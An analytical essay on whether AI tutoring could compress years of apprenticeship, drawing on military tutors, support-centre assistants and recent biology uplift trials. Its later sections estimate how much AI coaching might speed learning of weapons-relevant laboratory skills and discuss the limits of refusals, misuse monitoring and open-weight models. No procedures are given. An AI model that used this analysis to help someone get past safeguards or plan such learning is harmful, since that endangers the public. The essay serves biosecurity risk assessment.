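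A sensor-based tutor should therefore help most where learners can't see their important errors, but such a tutor is also hard to build for those tasks. The McGill group needed a simulator that reproduces the operation, neurosurgeons willing to be recorded performing it on the simulator, and measurements that distinguish good work from bad. Most crafts, including much laboratory work, have no such simulator. Cameras may eventually replace some of the sensors, and developers are already testing systems that track instruments in operating-room video. However, a camera can't measure how hard someone is pressing, though it might show the damage afterwards.

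## Has tutoring ever replaced years of experience?

The surgical trials lasted a single session, too short for anyone to learn to operate. A few military programmes lasted longer and compared their graduates with people who had done the job for years. The best known is the Digital Tutor, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) commissioned to train Navy computer technicians. After 16 weeks, its graduates solved twice as many network faults as technicians with about nine years' experience. The graduates probably were better at finding faults, but they seem to have been the strongest students in their classes, and the experienced technicians still appeared to do better on security.

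### How DARPA built the tutor

DARPA started the project in 2005, long before language models could teach. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports that the Navy was training about 2,000 new technicians a year to run its computer networks, but still referred about 5,000 faults a year to civilian experts on shore. DARPA wanted recruits to reach an experienced technician's level in 16 weeks, the length of the Navy's existing first course.

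The developers first asked respected technicians which problems had taught them most. They then recruited 24 specialists who had shown in a half-hour audition that they could teach one person well. These tutors taught nearly all of a 16-week course to 15 recruits, and the developers recorded the sessions. Someone who knew the material, usually one of the tutors, reviewed the recordings and worked with an engineer to turn them into software. Recruiting the tutors and running their course took about half of the digital tutor's budget. The whole project cost $35.5 million, according to Fletcher and Casebeer (2014), in *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*.

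Recording tutors at work is a practical way to capture some tacit knowledge, because experts who can't explain how they find a fault may still ask the right question when a learner goes wrong.

Learners worked on a real network that ran the same software as the Navy's ships, while the tutor tracked what they did and questioned them by text. Each problem took between a few minutes and about 40 minutes. When learners got stuck, the tutor rarely gave a hint or an answer. It reviewed what they already knew and asked why something had or hadn't happened. It also asked them to justify correct answers, and it left careless mistakes uncorrected until learners noticed the consequences. If they broke the system, they could restart it.

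Each topic had a fixed time of about a week, and fast learners got harder problems instead of finishing early. The programme therefore measured how much people could learn in 16 weeks rather than how long they took to become proficient.

Human staff remained important. Learners spent about six hours a day with the software and two more in a study session of about five people led by a Navy instructor. The software called an instructor when it couldn't handle a conversation. Instructors also kept discipline and taught learners how to physically handle equipment, and an outside expert often came at the end of the week to answer the hardest questions. The instructors were probably not the main source of technical knowledge, since learners outscored them on a written test after only four weeks, but nobody has tested the software without them.

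### Sixteen weeks against nine years

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded research centre, ran the main assessment in San Diego in spring 2012. It compared 12 graduates of the tutor, 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom and laboratory course, and 12 technicians who had served a little over nine years on average. All 36 participants worked in teams of three for two and a half days on faults taken from real requests for help. The results below come from Fletcher and Morrison's report and from an earlier draft, Morrison and Fletcher (2012), in *DARPA Digital Tutor*.

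| Test | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | On the job, about 9 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults solved, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 101 |
| Attempts that left new damage in the system | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Unnecessary steps per attempt | 0.48 | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| Finding and fixing security problems | 44% | 45% | 69% |
| Designing and building a network (out of 5) | 3.89 | 1.71 | 2.73 |
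| Interview with senior technicians (out of 5) | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Written test (out of 349) | 238 | 133 | 105 |

The tutor's graduates did best on fault-finding, the test closest to the job. Only their teams solved any of the hardest faults, and they did less damage while working. The damage matters because about a fifth of the Navy's requests for help come from faults that its own technicians introduced while repairing something else.

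Their lead in network design is much less certain, because each group had only two teams of six for that exercise. In the interviews, a score of 5 meant knowing as much as the examiners, so even the tutor's graduates were only about halfway to that level.

The experienced technicians scored 25 percentage points higher on security than the tutor's graduates. With four teams in each group, chance could explain the gap, but the experienced group had also led on security in 2009, against recruits taught mostly by the human tutors. Fletcher and Morrison offer a convincing explanation. The Navy recalled the expert security tutor soon after the original course began, and the substitutes mostly lectured, so the software's developers had no good security tutoring to copy. Security may also depend more on experience than other parts of the job do, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

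### What does an advantage of three SD mean?

Fletcher and Casebeer describe advantages of up to three standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage that large would mean that only about one experienced technician in 740 does as well as the average graduate of the tutor. A sample of twelve people is too small to establish such a precise figure.

The effect size for fault-finding also depends heavily on how it is calculated. Teams taught by the tutor averaged 132 points and experienced teams 70. Fletcher and Morrison divided this gap by the spread between teams' totals, about 13 points, and got 4.19 SD after correcting for small samples. Morrison and Fletcher had earlier compared the same scores problem by problem. Tutored teams averaged 3.78 points out of 5 per problem and experienced teams 2.00, with a spread of about 2.1, which gives 0.85 SD.

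Both calculations are arithmetically correct. A team's total covers about 35 problems, so good and bad luck evens out. Totals therefore vary much less, relative to the gap between the groups, than scores on single problems do, which makes the effect larger. But most tutoring trials measure the effect against the spread between individual people. Neither figure does, so neither is comparable with Bloom's two sigma. The number of faults solved is easier to interpret.

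The written test did score people individually, and the tutor's graduates outscored the experienced technicians by more than three SD. However, the experienced technicians, with nine years on the job, also scored 28 points lower than people who had just finished 35 weeks of classroom lessons, so the test probably measures recent study more than knowledge gained from experience. Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that experienced technicians were at a disadvantage, since many specialise and their training may be out of date.

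### How fair was the comparison?

The 12 graduates who took part in the practical exercises were not typical of their classes. They scored 62 points higher on the written test than 26 classmates who did not take part. Fletcher and Casebeer say the 12 were drawn at random, but a random draw would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. Perhaps someone chose the best students, or the 12 had extra preparation. Among graduates of the classroom course, by contrast, those who took part scored about the same as those who did not.

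The tutor still looks good after allowing for this. The 38 graduates who took the written test averaged about 196 points, compared with 105 for the experienced technicians. But among earlier students, those who knew more were also better at finding faults, so the other graduates would probably have found fewer faults than the 12 did.

It is also unclear how good the experienced technicians were. The 2012 draft says they were chosen to be representative of people with that much experience. The 2014 report says their commands had picked them as especially capable, which would make beating them more impressive.

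The choice of faults also favoured the tutor's graduates. The examiners took the faults from a database of about 20,000 requests for help, which ships had sent to shore when their own technicians couldn't solve a problem. Experienced technicians had spent years handing this kind of problem to someone else, while the recruits had spent 16 weeks practising difficult problems with a tutor that made them persist. The comparison shows how little practice people get at some parts of a job, as well as how much the tutor taught.

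IDA was independent of the developer, but the developer supplied some of the written questions and the staff who set up the faults. IDA and the Navy checked that the questions were relevant. Training should match the work it prepares people for, so a close match between course and test is less of a problem here than in school mathematics. The greater concern is that IDA didn't separately test whether graduates could handle systems they had not practised on.

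An earlier assessment, in 2010, avoided some of these problems by testing people individually. After seven weeks with the unfinished tutor, 20 students averaged 26.6 points out of 75 on fault-finding. Twenty graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7, although they had done slightly better on the military's aptitude test. This is good evidence that the tutor taught fault-finding much faster than the Navy's classroom course did. Experienced technicians did not take part, so the assessment doesn't show how the tutor's students compared with them.

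Software may not have been the main reason. In 2009, teams taught mostly by human tutors averaged 121 points on fault-finding, against 89 for technicians with about seven years' experience, though chance could explain that gap. Graduates taught by the software and those taught by human tutors did about equally well on the written questions that both assessments used. The software seems to have preserved most of the human tutors' results at a lower cost for each extra student.

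Learners also practised far more than in any of the school trials. They trained full-time, eight hours a day for 16 weeks, or about 640 hours, compared with about 15 hours of Gemini in Sierra Leone. Someone studying for an hour each evening would need almost two years to reach 640 hours. The 12 graduates were also recruits with high aptitude scores, averaging around the 81st percentile.

Other developers would struggle to repeat the project because IDA published few details of how the software worked. *DARPA Digital Tutor*, a set of notes on the project by the independent researcher Matuschak, calls the published design "too scant to build on". IDA also did not test retention or performance at sea. Morrison and Fletcher recommended retesting graduates after 12 to 18 months, which would have shown whether their skill lasted or had peaked just after an intensive course.

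### What happened after the trial

The Navy made the tutor part of a longer course. In 2015 the Navy News Service, the Navy's own publicity outlet, reported that the first 18 students had graduated after 27 weeks. The tutor taught the middle part of the course, between an introduction to computing and naval communications and a final phase on the Navy's shipboard systems. The usual route took 37 weeks, so the new course saved ten weeks, or 27%, which is substantial but much less than the nine years in the headline comparison. The Navy planned to train 800 students this way over three years.

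The Navy later redesigned its technician training again. It said the new curriculum was meant to cover the tasks of a sailor's first 18 to 24 months in the job. This was a more modest aim than DARPA's, which was for recruits to start as experts.

The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for an 18-week version to prepare veterans for civilian jobs. Of the first 100 students, 97 finished, and none dropped out for academic reasons. But 2,408 people had registered, 837 had completed a demanding application, and only about 200 of those met the entry requirements reasonably well. The programme had no comparison group, so we can't tell how well such determined people would have done on another course.

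Reports of the veterans' starting pay conflict. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017), an IDA summary, gives an average of $73,000, which is typical for technicians with three to five years' experience. Fletcher and Casebeer had reported $65,000. *Digital Tutor Veterans Pilot Program* (Lepper and Newkirk, 2017) gives an average of $54,500, rising to $73,400 about three years later.

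The lowest starting salary figure comes from Lepper and Newkirk, who had the most reason to report a high one because Newkirk co-founded Acuitus, the company that built the tutor. Their figure leaves out bonuses and covers some later students, which may explain part of the difference. But if it is roughly right, employers did not at first pay these graduates like people with years of experience. Lepper and Newkirk blame sceptical employers and graduates who took the first job they were offered. The later pay rises are consistent with that explanation, but also with the simpler one that graduates became more valuable as they gained experience.

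### Sherlock and the rare fault

In the 1980s, the psychologist Alan Lesgold and colleagues built Sherlock, a tutor for US Air Force technicians who worked on a test station for aircraft electronics. The technicians diagnosed faults on a simulated station and could ask for help. According to Fletcher and Morrison, 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job. They cite two chapters that Lesgold co-wrote, one with Sherrie Gott in 2000 and one with Martin Nahemow in 2001, so the figure comes from one of the tutor's developers.

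The claim compares Sherlock with four years of work only on rare faults, and technicians spend most of their hours on other things. This helps explain why an hour with Sherlock seems to be worth more than 300 hours of work, given that four years of full-time work is about 8,000 hours. In an invented example, a technician who meets a rare fault every two months sees 24 in four years. A simulator that presents one an hour can provide the same practice in 24 hours, even if the technician learns no more from each fault than at work.

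Sherlock may therefore have helped mainly by removing the wait for the next fault. A simulator can do this for any skill where useful cases are rare and the computer can imitate them well. This doesn't mean 25 hours could replace the rest of those four years, in which technicians also learn routine maintenance and how to work with colleagues. Sherlock's users were already technicians, so the claim isn't about complete novices either.

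### Suggestions from the best agents

The closest modern counterpart comes from a customer-support centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave them an assistant, based on an early version of OpenAI's GPT, that suggested replies during each chat. The assistant was trained on past chats, including information about which ones the best agents had handled, so it could pass on some of those agents' habits without anyone writing them down.

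Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the best gained little speed and lost a little quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The company mostly did not randomize who got the assistant first, but because it introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

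Most of these figures describe assisted performance, and an agent who simply sent the suggested replies would look experienced without having learned much. But the researchers could also measure unassisted performance, because the assistant sometimes stopped working. During these outages, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they had it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

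The agents had therefore learned something lasting, unlike the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who let a chatbot write their code. One likely reason is that the agents stayed responsible for each conversation. Many times a day for months, they had to read each suggestion, decide whether it fitted, and deal with the customer's response. But the outage results measure speed more than quality, and the tool shortened learning by months rather than years, in a job where people reach a good standard fairly quickly anyway.

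### What the cases have in common

Each case involved a limited range of problems. A Navy network or a test station can fail in many ways, but experts can list the important ones, and customers of one company tend to ask similar questions. Experts also supplied the material. They chose problems for the two military tutors and left a record of good chats for the support assistant.

Learners in all three also found out quickly whether what they tried had worked. A network problem took at most about 40 minutes, and a customer could say within minutes that a suggestion had failed. Mistakes did little harm, so learners could make many of them. Navy recruits could restart a broken network, Sherlock's users worked on a simulation, and a support agent who handled one chat badly soon had another.

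No study removed these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which are essential. The Navy course's security lessons come closest to such a test, because they had the same students and software as the rest of the course but lacked the expert tutoring. On security, the graduates did no better than people taught in a classroom.

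## How much of the apprenticeship behind dangerous skills could coaching remove?

The military tutors worked best where experts had prepared the problems and learners found out within minutes whether a repair had worked. Dangerous technical work, such as building a weapon, only partly meets these conditions. A coach could therefore speed up only part of the apprenticeship, which would limit the total time saved. If coaching doubled the speed of learning in 40% of a ten-year apprenticeship, the whole would still take eight years. If it tripled the speed in 80%, the whole would take less than five. No trial has measured this share for any dangerous skill, so nobody knows which example is more realistic.

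### Does dangerous work suit tutoring?

Tutors have mostly succeeded where five conditions held. Dangerous skills differ from one another, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Condition | Where tutoring worked | Dangerous technical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known correct method | Teachers had checked the solutions | Usually for basic skills, less often for the whole project |
| Visible errors | A program fails, or an answer is wrong | A bad result may not show which step caused it |
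| Quick feedback | Seconds to minutes | Immediate for calculations, often days or weeks for physical work |
| Cheap repetition | The learner simply starts again | An attempt may use up supplies, injure the learner or attract attention |
| A prepared curriculum | Experts chose and ordered the tasks | Exists for civilian skills, but not for the project |

The basics come closest to meeting all five. State weapons programmes recruited people who already had civilian training, but a novice would first have to learn much of what a science student learns. Textbooks and courses already cover this material, so an AI tutor could probably teach its concepts and calculations about as well as the Harvard tutor taught physics.

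The right method is less certain when someone has to combine the basics into something that works. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that written instructions always need adapting, because equipment, supplies and local expertise differ from those where the instructions originated. The learner still has to find out which of a coach's suggestions work.

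Choosing what to try is also something current AI does badly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually did. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. An experienced scientist might supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The laboratory's choice was not necessarily the only good one, though, so the scores may understate how useful the agents' advice would be.

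Raw results are also harder to read than tidy textbook examples, because everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test with 100 routine tasks, because older tests relied on images that scientists had selected for publication. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still had weaknesses.

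Feedback is slow because physical tests take time, and better software can't remove that wait. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer at once and almost for free, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The paper is about AI systems that do research, but a human learner has the same wait. In a medical example from Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, AI shortens the computer work, but laboratory testing still takes weeks. The pattern seems to be general. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

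Secrecy makes repeated practice harder than it was for the Navy recruits, who could restart a broken network. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, covert programmes usually start with little relevant expertise, and the way they organize work to avoid detection hinders learning.

An AI could try to write the missing curriculum itself, much as the AI tutors in the GRE study planned lessons for a well-documented exam. Nobody has shown that a language model can do this in a field where experts have written little down, and for dangerous skills nobody should publish such a demonstration.

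### A limit on the time saved

Call the share of an apprenticeship that a coach can speed up *p*, and call the number of times faster that share goes *s*. If the apprenticeship used to take ten years, the coached part now takes 10 × *p* ÷ *s* years and the rest still takes 10 × (1 − *p*). Dividing the old total by the new one gives

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if only part of it can be split among several processors.

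| Share coached (*p*) | Speed of that share (*s*) | Overall speed-up | Ten years become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2 times | 1.25 | 8 years |
| 0.4 | 3 times | 1.36 | 7.3 years |
| 0.4 | Unlimited | 1.67 | 6 years |
| 0.8 | 2 times | 1.67 | 6 years |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 2.14 | 4.7 years |
| 0.8 | Unlimited | 5 | 2 years |

If *s* is unlimited, the coached part takes no time and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is the largest speedup any coach can provide. Doubling the speed of 80% of an apprenticeship saves as much time as making 40% of it instantaneous. Improving a tutor therefore has limited effect unless it can also help with more of the work.

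The tutoring trials offer some evidence on *s*, but only for tasks that suit tutoring. Students with the LISP tutor finished their exercises in 15 hours instead of 26.5, so *s* was about 1.8. If a coach achieved that speedup in 40% of a ten-year apprenticeship, the whole would go about 1.2 times as fast and take a little over eight years. If the coach achieved it in 80%, the whole would go about 1.6 times as fast and take about six and a half years.

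There is no comparable evidence on *p* for dangerous skills, and the closest thing to a measurement is a historical case. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant that took five years to produce a weapon designed at another site. Visiting designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the plant then took three years of experiments. If those three years were part of the five, as seems likely, better teaching could have saved at most two of the five years, or 40%.

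This is one case, and it concerns a factory rather than a person. The three years of experiments might also have been shorter if better advice had ruled out some of the failures in advance. The formula can allow for this by giving each part its own speedup. Suppose half of an apprenticeship is spent on quick tasks that go three times faster with a coach, and the other half on slow tasks. If coaching does nothing for the slow tasks, the whole apprenticeship goes 1.5 times faster. If it reduces the number of slow attempts from 40 to 30, the whole goes 1.85 times faster, even though each slow attempt takes as long as before.

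The formula also assumes that the learner does one thing at a time. Someone who studies while waiting for a physical process to finish saves no time by studying faster, because the wait is just as long. In that case, the formula overstates the benefit.

Researchers could measure *p* in a harmless craft that has slow steps and hidden errors, such as glazing pottery or repairing scientific instruments. They could run a trial that measures how long novices take to become proficient and times each part of the training separately. The result would not transfer exactly to a dangerous skill, but it would be better than a guess based on algebra lessons.

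### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most direct test so far is a trial by Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on dual-use laboratory work, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the 95% interval is very wide, with the AI group's success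 rate anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models in that setting, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Does the novice need to learn the skill at all?

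The plain chatbot that harmed learning in Türkiye still helped pupils solve more problems while they had it. Someone who only wants a result can keep using the chatbot, so their assisted performance may matter more for security than what they have learned.

This changes what the apprenticeship has to achieve. It used to have to produce someone who could work without the master, but a novice who can work with help only from an AI may be just as dangerous. If the AI can reliably do a calculation or interpret a result, the novice never has to learn how. In the formula, *s* is then effectively unlimited for that part of the training, and the only limit is the share of the work that the AI can't do.

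Novices with AI can already do very well on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of these tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four.

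Scale Labs, one of the organizations behind the study, concludes that an AI can sometimes help a novice approximate years of study in hours. The word "approximate" matters because the study measured what people could do with the AI, not whether they learned anything. The models often did better alone than the novices using them did, which suggests that the novices were mainly passing on the AI's answers, and not always the best ones.

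The computer tasks also involved no physical work. In the laboratory trial, people could use the AI throughout their sessions, and most still did not finish. People with AI help thus did very well on the computer tasks and poorly in the laboratory, although the two studies differed in tasks, models and participants.

An AI can't easily help with a step that depends on the hands unless it has sensors, as the McGill tutors did. Without sensors, it relies on the novice to notice that something is worth reporting. A novice may carry on without asking about a sample that an experienced worker might recognize as slightly wrong.

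Camera glasses and live spoken advice could reduce this problem, since the learner wouldn't have to stop or know what to ask. The tutor that watched adults do calculus by hand didn't detectably increase how much they learned, but live help may still improve what people can do while they are receiving it.

### Why coaching might save more

The models in the laboratory trial are now old. One of the trial's researchers points out, in a commentary published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, that companies released four leading models while the trial was running. Better models would help most if bad advice had caused many of the failures, and there is some evidence that it did. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that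 2026 models no longer make, and had handled badly worded questions less well.

Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill had therefore begun with wrong advice. That suggests a larger *p* than the trial's main result does, because a coach can correct advice more easily than it can teach hands-on skill. But we can't tell how many of those participants would have succeeded with the right advice, since some would have made other mistakes later.

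Newer models save time on computer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is one of the few trials to measure how long people took to reach a fixed standard. However, a computer can check a program's speed immediately, and the newer model may have done more of the work itself rather than teaching people to do it.

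Most tutoring trials used only text, and images may help a coach find errors that a novice can't describe. METR notes that 40% of the people with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better on the one task where they could check. This is weak evidence against images, because people who were struggling may have uploaded more. Current models also interpret images better than those of 2025 did.

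Determined learners would probably practise more than the participants in most trials. Active Site's participants had at most 39 four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the subject at home. Those 156 hours are about a quarter of the time Navy recruits spent with the Digital Tutor. More practice would help people with or without AI, but a coach that is always available would let someone working alone use the time better.

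A person with some training may gain more from AI coaching than a complete novice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. In an early study with GPT-4, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 points for the students, but these gains were not statistically significant. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, the pupils who were already doing well also gained most from AI. If this pattern holds, trials with novices understate the benefit to people who are halfway through an apprenticeship. But far fewer people have that training, and they have less left to learn.

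Even a modest benefit at each stage of a project can greatly increase a novice's chance of finishing. In an invented example, a novice who has a 30% chance of getting through each of three stages has a 2.7% chance of finishing, assuming that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. If a coach raises the chance at each stage to 40%, the chance of finishing rises to 6.4%. An AI coach could therefore increase the number of people who complete an apprenticeship even if it makes little difference to how long one takes.

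### Why coaching might save less

By the same arithmetic, a novice's chance of finishing can stay low if the coach can't help with one of the stages. If the chance of getting through the last stage is only 1%, a novice with a coach for the first two has a 0.16% chance of finishing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that assessments of new technology often look only at the first stage of a weapons programme, although each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the work done before it. Active Site's trial also covered only part of a project, since the organizers provided an equipped laboratory and the participants did not have to combine their results.

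People who disagree about tacit knowledge mostly disagree about *p*. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory work from hands-on mentors, partly because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on remembering how things should look or feel. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They use case studies, including one of a Norwegian extremist who carried out demanding technical work alone, to identify elements of success that a language model could put into words.

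The Norwegian case shows that at least one determined person could manage without a master. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or whether the work was as hard as the projects that took states many years. The state programmes are an equally poor guide because they may overstate the difficulty. They aimed for reliable, large-scale production and had to invent much of what they needed. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* treats the share of expertise that can't be put into words as an open question for experiments, which seems right.

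Some know-how is held by a team. If a project needs several specialists, coaching only some of them may save no time. For example, if four people train at the same time, each needing two years to learn a different skill, and a coach halves the time for only three of them, training the team still takes two years. An AI that can explain all four subjects could help team members understand one another, and might let one person do work that used to need two. But the members would still have to learn to work together, and no trial has tested whether an AI tutor can help a team do that on a technical project.

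A coach also can't provide equipment, money or a place to work. If an estimate of the apprenticeship includes time spent getting these, *p* is smaller.

Many AI models will refuse to act as the coach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants reported that safety filters caused them little trouble, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). Companies have since strengthened their safeguards, so that figure may not apply to the latest models.

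Coaching may be easier to detect than a single question because it takes months. If a company had a 1% chance of noticing misuse in each session, and sessions were independent, it would have an 87% chance of noticing at least once in 200 sessions. But a system that misses one conversation is likely to miss similar ones, so the real figure would be lower. Anthropic (2026) reports disrupting misuse of Claude in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Such reports show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses.

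Refusals and monitoring protect less against the early part of an apprenticeship, because a company can't refuse to teach basic science without also turning away students and researchers. Its safeguards have to concentrate on the more specialized steps. A company also can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. How much refusals slow a learner therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, and on whether the learner needs the help that open-weight models can't give.

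### Do risk assessments use evidence from education?

Published risk assessments mostly measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI than with existing tools such as the internet. They make little use of results from tutoring trials. Hong and colleagues cite the Harvard physics trial as an example of how randomized trials can produce surprising results, but they don't use its effect size to predict AI's effect on laboratory work.

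AI companies rely on tests closer to the dangers they worry about. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists red teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help), two trials of how much the model helps people with written biology tasks, and automated tests. None of these measured whether people learned a skill. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it introduced stricter protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons.

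Later assessments are also uncertain. Anthropic has two levels of chemical and biological capability, and it treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower one, which concerns known weapons, but not the higher. It judges that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, and notes that this judgment is uncertain. A company can reasonably take precautions at this point without knowing *p*, because the harm could be so great. But we can't infer from its classification of a model how many months or years of training the model would save.

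Effect sizes from schools don't convert into training time, so leaving them out is sensible. A company that treated small gains in schools as reassuring could be badly wrong, and large gains are an equally poor reason for alarm.

The methods of education research are more useful. Tutoring researchers have learned to test people with and without the AI, measure how much they use it, and test them again later. Uplift studies mostly test people while they have the AI. That is the right choice if people would keep the AI, but it can't show whether taking it away would stop them. Some researchers do consider people's skill in using AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes a pre-release study of a model with 527 teams of non-experts. The researchers tried to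 balance earlier experience with language models across the groups, because a difference between groups might otherwise have reflected that experience.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants assessments to use more evidence about real work, but from practising scientists rather than schools. She recommends observing what scientists can do with AI in their experiments, what problems they meet and how they solve them. Observers would see obstacles that a written test misses. They would learn less about novices, who have different problems, so these observations can't replace trials like Active Site's.

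Expert judgement has not been a reliable substitute for such trials. Before Active Site's results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. They overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. METR reports that several people then lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

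The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters also associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This forecast is about risk rather than training time, but it is consistent with the same limit as the formula. Even a very large improvement in one part of the work leaves other obstacles in place.

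METR's commentary proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year, so that companies can check whether their quicker tests still predict what people can do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which a large AI company can afford, but it took four people more than a year. According to the commentary, the main obstacle is a lack of skilled staff rather than money.
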